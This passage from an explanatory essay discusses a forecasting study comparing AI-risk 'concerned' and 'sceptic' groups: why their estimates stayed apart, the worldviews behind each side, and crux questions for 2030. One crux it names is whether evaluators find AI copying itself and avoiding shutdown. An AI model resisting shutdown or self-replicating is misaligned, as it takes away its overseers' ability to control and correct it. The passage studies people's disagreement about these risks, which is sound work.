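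| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, and nearly all of that change came from the concerned group. Even this may have had little to do with persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so they were responding to events, as Amodei was in 2026.

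Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. They also agreed about much of the future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

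Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to broader views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. But the sceptics said they would respond more to real demonstrations than to theory, and the incidents of summer 2026 come closer to such demonstrations than anything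 available in 2023.

Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely treat a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence than follow it out of loyalty, as members of a camp might well do.

We can't tell from the study whether Tegmark's camps would persist in the same way. The institute recruited people because they disagreed strongly, most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters from outside the AI safety community, and the study lasted only eight weeks. Members of Camp A and Camp B often agree that the risk is high but disagree about what to do, so they might have either more or less to learn from each other than the study's participants did.

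People sometimes change camps. One of Tegmark's readers used to think it best to build superintelligence "before someone evil" did, but abandoned that view after realising how hard alignment is. Another reader commented that nobody could have explained this to the first reader faster than they had learned it by trying.

The institute's study measured forecasts, but people with very different forecasts can want the same policies. One of the sceptics thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. In a poll about pausing AI, this person might have given the same answer as the concerned group.
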